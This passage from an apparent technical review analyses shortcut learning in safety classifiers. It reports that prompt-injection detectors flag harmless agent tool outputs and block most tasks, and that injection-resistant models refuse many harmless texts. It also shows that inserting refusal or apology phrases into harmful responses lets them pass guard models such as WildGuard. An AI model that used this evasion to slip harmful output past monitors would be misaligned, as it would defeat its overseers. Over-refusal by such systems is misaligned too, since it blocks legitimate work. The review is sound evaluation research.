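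5. A test on counterexamples, such as neutral pairs with a negation, checked whether the model predicted the associated label (here "contradiction") more often than on pairs without the pattern.
6. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new text without being told the original label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again.
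7. For every accepted rewrite, Ravuru and Srivastava computed the paired shift Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text), where "label" is the one associated with the pattern. They confirmed a pattern if the average probability fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01.

One can reconstruct the counts in the third and fourth steps from the published rates. On the held-out 30%, about 158 of 500 contradiction pairs had a negation word in the second sentence, compared with about 140 of 1,000 other pairs. The odds are 158/342 and 140/860, which gives a ratio of about 2.8, close to the reported 2.86. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for the word "never" alone, but its tables give it for a whole list of negation words.)

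Testing 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, and a plain 5% threshold would let through up to 26 unrelated pairs. UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and accepts the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 · k / 516. This procedure is designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted pairs. It is less strict than Bonferroni, which is designed to avoid even one false discovery, and it suits this stage because later tests can still remove mistakes.

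All ten patterns passed the fifth step on both models, so the removal test alone explains why nine patterns were confirmed on BERT and only six on RoBERTa. Five of the ten are listed below, with the average shift in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Rewritten pairs | Shift, BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
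| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association need not lead to reliance. I doubt it shows this. Its shift on BERT is larger than that of a pattern they confirmed, and it failed the test because there were only 27 pairs. By their calculation, a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. The three patterns that only BERT uses are better evidence, since they moved RoBERTa by less than 3 points.

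The count of nine also overstates how many separate shortcuts BERT has. Three of the nine measure word overlap in slightly different ways, and five involve negation or words like "always". When a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. The shift for one pattern can therefore include the effect of others, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper bound.

On sentiment, UNMASK tested and rejected five patterns from one collection of reviews and eight from another, all of them lists of sentiment words. Removing these words shifted BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express what the task measures. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had to preserve each review's sentiment when it removed the words, so BERT still had other evidence for the same label. The result doesn't conflict with the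 triggers that made sentiment classifiers collapse, because those triggers were added to the text. It also comes from a single training run of one model.

UNMASK can also use the patterns to repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of 16 groups defined by the label and by which of eight identities a comment mentions. They retrained only the last layer of each model, on examples chosen so that each pattern was equally common with both labels. This raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had earlier reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand, so the automatic patterns did about as well.

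This is good evidence that the patterns are useful, but weaker evidence for the removal test. Using all ten patterns on BERT gave 70.7%, and leaving out the one that had failed a stricter removal test gave 71.8%. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The removal test also doesn't show whether a feature is relevant to the task. Its largest shift on this task, about 67 points, was for derogatory words such as "idiot", which are relevant to toxicity.

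### Errors in the rewritten texts

If a language model proposes a bad pattern, it does little harm, because UNMASK's statistical tests can reject it. A bad rewrite is more serious because it can change the text's correct label. The classifier is then right to change its prediction, but UNMASK counts that change as reliance on the pattern.

One reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. If the true failure rate on inference is 10%, and BERT's probability for the old label rightly falls by 90 points each time, these failures alone would lower the average by 9 points, more than the whole shift for negation words. This is close to a worst case, because the failures were slight, such as "never" becoming "rarely". The reviewer also checked only five rewrites per pattern, too few to tell which patterns the failures affect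 most.

Both models received the same rewrites, so if the labels had changed, both models should have reacted. RoBERTa barely moved on the three patterns that only BERT uses. The shifts of 11 to 15 points for word overlap and sentence length are also larger than a 10% failure rate could produce. For the remaining two patterns, both about negation, altered labels could in principle account for the whole effect.

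Ravuru and Srivastava chose Qwen3-32B to check rewrites partly because it comes from a different developer than GPT-4o, which makes it less likely to approve a rewrite merely for its style. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection with many disputed cases. On a safety task, the checking model might also share the classifier's shortcut.

The removal test compares each rewrite only with its original, so a drop could come from rewriting in general, for example because GPT-4o's phrasing differs from the training data's. The tiny shifts on sentiment suggest that this effect is small, but reviews are a different kind of text. A control rewrite, with changes of similar size that leave the pattern in place, would show whether rewriting alone causes the drop, just as a control insertion does for inserted text. This control may matter even more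 for safety classifiers, because a language model may refuse to rewrite the most harmful texts or may tone them down. A toned-down text can get a lower unsafe score whether or not the pattern is gone.

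## Refusal phrases that make harmful responses pass as safe

The refusal audit by Feng and colleagues, published in August 2026, traces one suspected shortcut from the training data to the behaviour of nine safety classifiers. It starts from the finding that refusals in two training collections are almost never labelled harmful.

### Refusals in the training data

WildGuard was trained on data from WildGuardMix, which labels each response for whether it is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. The GuardReasoner models were trained on a larger collection, GR-Train. Feng and colleagues counted how often each combination of the two labels occurs in responses to harmful prompts.

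| Refusal label | Harm label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are unharmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train (0.6%) are harmful. A classifier that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful, regardless of content, would be right on 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

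This pattern follows from how researchers build such data. For *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers recategorised those that didn't match the intended label. They didn't ask for responses that refuse and then give the harmful content anyway. They added 1,167 trickier compliant responses, many with warnings or caveats, but most of these answer harmless prompts. Such examples can teach a classifier that a warning is not a refusal, but not that harmful content can follow a refusal.

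The zero in the table is also partly due to how Rao and colleagues define compliance. They count a refusal followed by compliance as compliance, so a harmful response that opens with an apology belongs in the last row. Because the table counts only labels, it doesn't show how many of the 8,341 harmful responses contain a refusal phrase. Probably few do, given how the researchers produced them, but a text search would give the number.

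*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built GR-Train by combining four public collections. WildGuard's training data supplied 86,759 of the 127,544 examples, so GR-Train is not an independent second case.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern two years earlier in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024), which used chatbot responses from a security company, with 28,194 in the training set. They report that 82% of the non-toxic responses contained "I cannot" and 81% "I'm sorry". These figures alone don't show that the phrases predict the label, because that also depends on how many toxic responses contain them. If 82% of the toxic responses also contained "I cannot", the phrase wouldn't help predict the label. If only 5% did, and the two classes were equally large, 94% of the responses with the phrase would be non-toxic. Cheng and colleagues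 write that models learn this correlation, but they illustrate it with a single example, in which their own more robust classifier mostly ignored the phrases.

### The test and its metric

Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers from six families: WildGuard, two sizes each of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard (in strict mode), and two Nemotron models from NVIDIA. The Nemotron models were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or on data derived from it. The test used 282 harmful responses from the WildGuard test set and 394 from the Aegis2 test set.

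The three cues were a plain refusal, the same refusal after an apology, and a greeting followed by a refusal. The researchers inserted each cue and each of the three controls in turn at the start of a response. They also tried the cues at the end and in the middle, just before the sentence nearest the midpoint. They never split or changed an original sentence.

Their main measure is the detection failure rate. Let D be the set of harmful responses and P the three cues. Let I_p(x) be 1 if the classifier labels response x harmful without cue p and unharmful with it, and 0 otherwise. Then, for a given position,

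detection failure rate = (1 / |D|) · Σ_{x ∈ D} max_{p ∈ P} I_p(x).

The maximum means a response counts if any of the three cues flips it, as if an attacker could try all three and keep the one that works. The denominator is the number of all harmful responses, including those the classifier missed without a cue, so the rate can't exceed the classifier's recall. The control rate uses the same formula with the three controls in place of the cues.

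This denominator makes classifiers that catch few harmful responses look more robust. With refusals at the end of the Aegis2 responses, the rate is 59.4% for WildGuard and 39.1% for the smaller Llama Guard 3. Before the refusals were added, WildGuard caught 84.8% of those responses and Llama Guard caught 48.7%. Among the responses that each had caught, the refusals flipped 70% for WildGuard and 80% for Llama Guard.

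### Results at the start of a response

The table gives results on WildGuard's test set, in percent of the harmful responses.

| Classifier | Training data | Recall before insertion | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.38 | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.11 | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.53 | 15.96 | 5.67 |
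| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.18 | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.41 | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.60 | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.21 | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.28 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.89 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard's result doesn't depend on allowing three attempts. The refusal with an apology alone flipped 37.72% of the harmful responses to safe, and the other two cues flipped no others. WildGuard had already missed 32.6% before any cue was added, so someone who could add this one sentence would get about 70% of the harmful responses past it.

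Refusals also affected both GuardReasoner models much more than controls did, by 16.7 and 10.3 percentage points. For the two Nemotron models, the differences were only 0.3 and 1.4 points. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, the difference was about 2 points, or six responses out of 282. At the start of a response, these last two models' results are closer to those of the Nemotron models than to WildGuard's, although Feng and colleagues call the shortcut widespread.

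Some of the published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 282. WildGuard's 37.72% fits 106 out of 281, so the researchers may have dropped an output they couldn't read. This hardly affects the comparison.

The rates with three refusal phrases are also not the worst case. With six, the rate rose to 28.1% for the smaller GuardReasoner and 18.4% for the larger one, while WildGuard's rose less, to 38.1%. The researchers didn't add more controls to match, so the control rates in the table are not a fair baseline for these figures.

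### Position and model size

The next table gives the detection failure rate, in percent, for refusals at the start, middle and end of a response.

| Classifier | WildGuard test, start | Middle | End | Aegis2 test, start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
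| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 | 8.5 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 39.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 | 4.3 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

WildGuard clearly makes this error even when the refusal comes after the start of a response. On the Aegis2 responses, the refusals changed the verdict from harmful to safe for more than half of all harmful responses at every position. The Nemotron models were less sensitive than the others throughout.

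Both Llama Guard models were affected most by a refusal at the end. This may be the same shortcut, or the models may give extra weight to the last text in their input. There were no controls at the end, so the two explanations can't be separated. The pattern recurs on a third collection, BeaverTails, which has 1,733 harmful responses. There, refusals at the end flipped 39.4% for the smaller Llama Guard, compared with 17.0% at the start.

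Three model families include two sizes, which allows 18 comparisons across positions and test sets. The smaller model has the higher rate in 16 of them, and the average difference is 6 to 8 points in each family. The controls suggest that small models are not simply easier to disturb. At the start of a response, the control rates of the two sizes differ by about one point at most, and GuardReasoner's larger model has the higher control rate. Size explains little across families, however, since WildGuard has seven billion parameters and the highest rate in five of the six columns.

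### More complete refusals

Feng and colleagues tested whether a fuller refusal has a larger effect on WildGuard by splitting two of the cues into pieces and inserting the pieces, one at a time, at the start of the 282 responses.

| Inserted text | Share of harmful responses that flipped |
|---|---|
| End of the refusal sentence, without the part that refuses | 0% |
| Bare statement of inability | 4.6% |
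| The same with a verb | 10.0% |
| Full plain refusal | 21.4% |
| Apology alone | 7.1% |
| Apology and bare statement of inability | 16.0% |
| Apology and full refusal | 37.7% |

The effect rises with each addition. Length probably doesn't explain this, since the two six-word controls, a fact about a capital city and a promise of information, flipped 0.7% and 0%. The phrase without a refusal also had no effect, although its words appear in the strongest cue.

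However, the more complete cues are also closer to the stock refusals in WildGuardMix, so WildGuard may have learned these specific sentences as much as the idea of refusing. Two other complete refusals support this reading. One begins by describing the chatbot as helpful and flipped 15.0%. The other declines to give information on the topic and flipped 7.1%, no more than an apology without a refusal.

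Other classifiers respond to different wordings. Against the smaller GuardReasoner, the refusal to give information was the strongest of six phrases, at 18.9%, and the plain refusal was the weakest, at 10.0%. The smaller Llama Guard seems more sensitive to refusals in general, since the rates for all six phrases were between 16.0% and 19.5%. An auditor who tested only the wording that works best on WildGuard would underestimate the problem in some other classifiers.

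### Whether the training data cause the shortcut

Inserting a phrase is an experiment, so it gives strong evidence that WildGuard relies on refusals, as long as the insertion doesn't change the correct labels. The evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused this reliance is weaker, because Feng and colleagues compared existing classifiers and didn't retrain any with different data. They describe the resulting order of the classifiers only as consistent with the imbalance.

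Existing classifiers differ in many ways besides their data. WildGuard is a Mistral model that outputs its labels directly. GuardReasoner is a set of Llama models trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o and then on examples they sometimes got wrong. One of the Nemotron models also reasons before it answers. It was trained on a dataset connected with *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which trained its reasoning models on output from DeepSeek-R1. Any of these choices could affect how a classifier treats a refusal.

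Some of these differences can't explain the order. Both groups include a reasoning model, so reasoning alone doesn't protect a classifier. The larger GuardReasoner and the larger Nemotron model are both Llama models with about eight billion parameters, yet refusals exceeded controls by 10.3 points for one and 0.3 for the other. This is the closest match among the nine, but it is only one pair.

Training on refusal labels is harder to dismiss as an explanation. WildGuard and both GuardReasoner models learned to label refusals as well as harm, while neither Nemotron model gives a refusal label. Learning both tasks together might lead a classifier to confuse them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Llama Guard has no refusal label and still reacted strongly. Rao and colleagues had already trained a separate version of WildGuard for each task, and the response-harm version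 scored almost as well as the combined model (an F1 of 74.8 against 75.4). Inserting refusals into responses and running that version on them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

It is also unclear how the Aegis2 data would prevent the shortcut. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject. Feng and colleagues don't mention any added harmful responses that contain a refusal, and they don't say how many such responses Aegis2 contains. A refusal might therefore predict "safe" as reliably in Aegis2 as in WildGuardMix.

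The extra responses could still help by making it less accurate to classify responses by refusal alone. Suppose a collection has 1,000 harmful responses, none of them refusals, and 1,000 safe ones, of which 800 are refusals. The rule "refusals are safe and everything else is harmful" gets 90% right. Adding 800 safe responses that aren't refusals lowers this to 64%, although every refusal is still safe. A classifier now has to learn other signs of safety to do well, but it can still treat refusals as a sign of safety too.

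A direct test would train the same model twice on WildGuardMix, once with added harmful responses that open with a refusal and once with the same number of added ordinary harmful responses. If only the first version stopped reacting to refusals, the likely cause would be the lack of harmful responses with refusals in the original data. GuardReasoner's 114 harmful refusals can't replace this test because GuardReasoner and WildGuard differ in many other ways.

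### When the refusal label changes too

One possible explanation is that the inserted phrase makes the classifier mistake the response for a refusal and therefore label it harmless. This can be tested on the five classifiers that also label whether the chatbot refused. If the explanation is right, the refusal label should flip from "compliance" to "refusal" whenever the harm label flips to "unharmful".

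Feng and colleagues checked this for each combination of a harmful response and a cue at its start. The last column below follows from the other three by Bayes' rule.

| Classifier | Harm label flips | Refusal label flips | Harm flips with a refusal-label flip | Refusal-label flips with a harm flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 26.5% | 33.3% | 61.6% | 49% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 13.5% | 17.5% | 65.5% | 51% |
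| GuardReasoner 8B | 9.9% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7.0% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.1% | 9.9% | 18.6% | 6% |

The refusal and harm labels flip together more often than they would by chance. For WildGuard, the refusal label flipped in 33.3% of all cases but in 61.6% of those where the harm label flipped. In the other 38% of harm flips, the refusal label didn't change, so a change in that label can explain only part of the effect.

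That 38% may somewhat overstate the share of harm flips that happened while the classifier still recognised compliance. The researchers counted a flip in the refusal label only if the classifier had first called the response compliant. If it had wrongly called a harmful response a refusal from the start, that label could not flip. Separating those cases would show how large the overstatement is.

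The larger Qwen3Guard mislabelled the response as a refusal in about a tenth of cases, but only 6% of those errors came with a harm flip (last column). A classifier can therefore be wrong about whether the chatbot refused and still correctly label the response harmful. This gives some hope of repairing one judgement without damaging the other, which the researchers attempted by masking components inside the models. But an operator can't rely on the refusal label to find harm flips, because reviewing every response that WildGuard newly labels a refusal would miss up to 38% of them.

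### Apologies and pairwise judgements

General language models acting as safety judges show a related bias, though the published figures measure how judges compare paired responses, not how often they pass harmful ones as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 judges to compare each of 4,606 responses to 576 prompts with an apologetic copy of itself, showing each pair in both orders. The apology in their published example also declines to answer, so it closely resembles the strongest cue against WildGuard.

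Their score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the copy with the apology, minus the share in which it chose the original. They report a preference of up to 98%, and the detailed results list 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67, Command R Plus −2 and Command R −49.

A score of 98% shows that a judge favors apologetic responses, but not how often an apology would make it call a harmful response safe. When two texts are otherwise identical, even a tiny bias can decide between them. Suppose a judge would give a response a harm score of 0.97 and its apologetic copy 0.95. It could choose the copy every time, for a preference of 100%. A classifier with the same scores and a threshold of 0.5 would label both harmful, so its detection failure rate would be zero.

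A judge can also make errors and still have a preference near zero. If it chose the apologetic copy half the time and the original the other half, it would score zero without recognising any of the ties.

In a second test, the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's responses and had the judges compare them with another chatbot's. This shifted the first chatbot's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by more than 2 points with nine of the 11 judges. The effect was much smaller than in the first test, presumably because the responses now differed in substance, but it could still reverse a close safety comparison.

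Choosing the judge that agreed most often with human annotators would not have avoided the problem. That judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with them on 71% of pairs but had an apology preference of 66. Command R Plus had almost no apology preference but agreed on only 62% of pairs.

These judges are general models from 2023 and 2024, not classifiers trained on WildGuardMix, so some of the association between apologies and safety may exist before anyone trains a guard model. It may also have entered the training data through the labels. Rao and colleagues labelled the data with a slightly later version of the GPT-4 model that showed the strongest preference. On a sample of 500 items, its harm labels for responses matched the annotators' majority 82% of the time. If that version had the same bias, it could have labelled some harmful responses as unharmful because they contained an apology, and passed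 the bias on to WildGuard.

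## Trigger words that make harmless prompts look dangerous

Some words make a classifier more likely to label a harmless prompt unsafe, which is the opposite of a refusal phrase's effect. The clearest recent examples come from prompt-injection detectors, which are safety classifiers that label text unsafe if it is meant to make a language model abandon its instructions.

Many of these detectors screen what an agent reads. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as email or a bank account. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for 97 simulated tasks that contained no attacks. A detector called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool outputs, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. An average task needs three or four tool calls, and a single flag stops the task, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of them.

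If flagged texts go to reviewers instead, false alarms waste their time. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search of one month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. Automatic filtering left 123 matches, and 116 of them were false alarms. Of these false alarms, 53 were ordinary English and 29 came from people reporting or discussing attacks. A phrase list is cruder than a classifier, but a classifier that relied only on such phrases would make the same mistakes.

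### Identity terms in toxicity detection

The problem is older than chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier they had trained on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

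To measure the effect, they put about 50 identity terms into the same sentence templates, half of them toxic and half not. Two sentences from the same template differ only in the term, so any difference in score must come from the term.

Their repair added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. A control model got 4,620 random passages instead. For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. The gaps summed to 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the repaired model. There were about 50 terms and no gap can exceed 1, so these sums presumably cover all ten training runs of each model. The average gap would then have fallen from about 15 percentage points to 11. The sum for false negatives also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

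Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, later compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier whose developers had used this repair. They measured how often a toxic template sentence without a given term scored higher than a harmless one with it. This rate rose from 43% to 91% for "homosexual" and from 57% to 84% for "gay". On real comments, the improvement was clear for comments under 100 characters, where the developers had added most of the new data, but much smaller when longer comments were included. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which no data had been added.

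Commercial services still had the problem years later. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that Google's and Microsoft's services often flagged neutral sentences containing identity terms. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) reused Dixon and colleagues' templates and found that the services it tested tended to over-flag text about LGBTQ people and people of colour, while most of them missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

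### NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences written around words that are common in prompt injections. They call these trigger words, but in this report's terms they are cues.

1. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and in a collection of attacks. They picked the words with the largest R_b(w) − R_m(w), where R_b is a word's rank among the harmless prompts, R_m is its rank among the attacks, and the most frequent word has rank 1.
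2. GPT-4o-mini removed words that seemed unrelated to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word occurs in attacks, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (frequently). The 113 words with an average above 3 stayed.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one trigger word, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. It then checked them for anything like an attack, and people reviewed them all.

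The table gives the percentage of texts that each model labelled correctly. Li and Liu prompted the general models to act as detectors.

| Model | NotInject, one word | Two words | Three words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
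| Lakera Guard | 90.3 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 82.3 | 79.7 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 91.2 | 89.4 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

Li and Liu compare ProtectAI v2's overall accuracy of 57% with the 50% expected from random guessing. But every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100%, but it also misses most of the attacks.

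The classifiers in the first three rows flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so their results tell us little about trigger words. ProtectAI v2 is more informative because it handled ordinary harmless prompts fairly well and got worse when sentences contained more trigger words. But the topics changed too, which may also have contributed to the decline. Everyday questions make up 58 of the sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

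Newer general guard models rarely fail this test. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and four of those with three, while WildGuard flagged one and three, respectively. IBM's Granite was more sensitive, flagging two and twelve. These models look for harmful content in general, so they are less likely to learn the vocabulary of prompt injection.

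NotInject doesn't pair each sentence with a version that replaces the trigger word, so it can't isolate the word's effect as Dixon and colleagues' templates do. Li and Liu instead show the attention weights for one harmless question about whether the user can ignore a warning in some code. Attention weights determine how much information the network takes from each token when it updates its representation of another. ProtectAI v2 put very high weight on "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

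A high attention weight is weaker evidence than a change in output, because it doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the unsafe score, and later layers may discard the information. A direct test is to replace "ignore" with "fix", which leaves the question harmless, and check whether the unsafe score falls much further than it does after replacing another word.

### What InjecGuard's retraining changed

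Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. To reduce false alarms, they gave the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the model flagged one, they treated that token as a source of bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch.

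Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new sentences, instead of retraining it from scratch, raised NotInject accuracy only to 68.1%. Li and Liu also report that InjecGuard beats ProtectAI v2 by 30.8% in relative terms. Its average accuracy over the three kinds of test was 83.5%, compared with 63.8% for ProtectAI v2, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

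The NotInject result probably overstates how well the repair works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. On difficult harmless prompts from another source, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.2%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried a similar repair on their own detectors. It removed nearly all false alarms on harmless prompts written for the test, but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. None of their detectors reached an F1 score of 0.95 at any threshold that flagged at most 10% of those public prompts.

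Liu's results suggest the same. PIGuard, the detector that would have blocked most agent tasks, gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried. Its false alarm rate on tool outputs was almost identical to ProtectAI v2's (29.5% and 30.1%), although InjecGuard makes far fewer errors than ProtectAI v2 on NotInject. Trigger words may not explain these false alarms, since the flagged outputs were records and confirmations that contained no instructions. This format was probably rare in the detector's training data.

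A repair may also leave a narrower shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist injections on 61 harmless texts containing words like "ignore" and "override". Models trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of the texts regardless of topic. Models trained with the SecAlign method refused 3 to 7% of the general texts but 45 to 65% of those that also contained security terms, even though their training had included harmless security documents meant to prevent this error. The test is small and compares only two methods, so it doesn't show what effect the extra documents had.

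### Trigger words inside a specific application

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested detectors on prompts for six assistants, covering shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid-19 and Python. Each prompt opens with a normal question, continues with a linking phrase and ends with a second request. In the harmless prompts, the linking phrase contains a word from NotInject, but the second request is also normal. In the attacks, GPT-4o reworded the linking phrase to avoid familiar trigger words, and the second request is malicious. A classifier that relies on trigger words should flag the harmless prompts and miss the attacks.

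ProtectAI v2 flagged 27 to 82% of harmless prompts and missed 15 to 31% of attacks, depending on the assistant. Prompt Guard caught every attack but flagged nearly every harmless prompt for five of the six assistants. GPT-4o flagged 3 to 13% of harmless prompts and missed 7 to 16% of attacks, but it had also written the test prompts, which may have helped it.

The results for Fmops and InjecGuard look wrong. Fmops flagged nothing, although Li and Liu found that it flagged almost everything in NotInject. For five assistants, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts, so reversing its labels would have made it nearly perfect on them. Swapped labels in the evaluation could explain this, but not InjecGuard's more ordinary results for Python. Neither classifier's figures are safe to use without a rerun.

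Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors on prompts of this kind for three of the assistants. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of harmless test prompts and missed at most 0.2% of attacks. Accuracy on NotInject was 79.0%, lower than InjecGuard's, so the near-perfect scores are partly due to the test prompts being similar to the training data.

### Keywords in general guard models

Tasawong and colleagues looked for the same weakness in classifiers that cover all kinds of harmful prompts. They ranked the words in each classifier's training data by local mutual information (LMI) with each label and kept the top 100 per label. In WildGuard's data, the words with the highest LMI for "safe" come from questions, while harmful prompts are more often commands that use verbs such as "write" or "create".

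Classifiers flagged prompts made only of harmful-associated words more often as the prompts grew longer, and more often than prompts made of random words, though some of those prompts may have no clear correct label. When 100 safe-associated words were appended to 683 harmful prompts, WildGuard missed 20 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard missed 135. Based on their recall without the added words, they would have missed about 5 and 40, so the words account for roughly 15 and 95 of the misses. NVIDIA trained NemoGuard on Aegis2, the dataset used to train the two classifiers that refusals barely affected, so resistance to one shortcut evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

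To study a shift in keywords, Tasawong and colleagues compared six existing test sets without altering them. In XSTest, the safe prompts resemble WildGuard's safe training prompts, with 29% safe-associated and 13% harmful-associated words. In JailbreakBench, the figures are 4% and 31%. The false positive rates below follow from the published recall and precision. (For two Aegis entries the printed recall conflicts with the F1 score, and the table relies on the F1.)

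| Classifier | Safe prompts flagged, XSTest | Safe prompts flagged, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 18% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 15% | 26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 20% | 21% |
| Aegis Permissive 7B | 22% | 26% |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 30% | 39% |

WildGuard's large increase fits the keyword explanation, but other results don't. The safe prompts in JailbreakBench contain far fewer words from NemoGuard's list of harmful-associated words than the safe prompts in XSTest do (5% and 30%), yet NemoGuard flagged more of the JailbreakBench prompts. The harmful prompts in XSTest also share the vocabulary of WildGuard's safe training prompts, and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them. JailbreakBench's safe prompts may be harder for every classifier. The insertion tests are better evidence of reliance on keywords than this comparison.

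### Why an audit must test both directions

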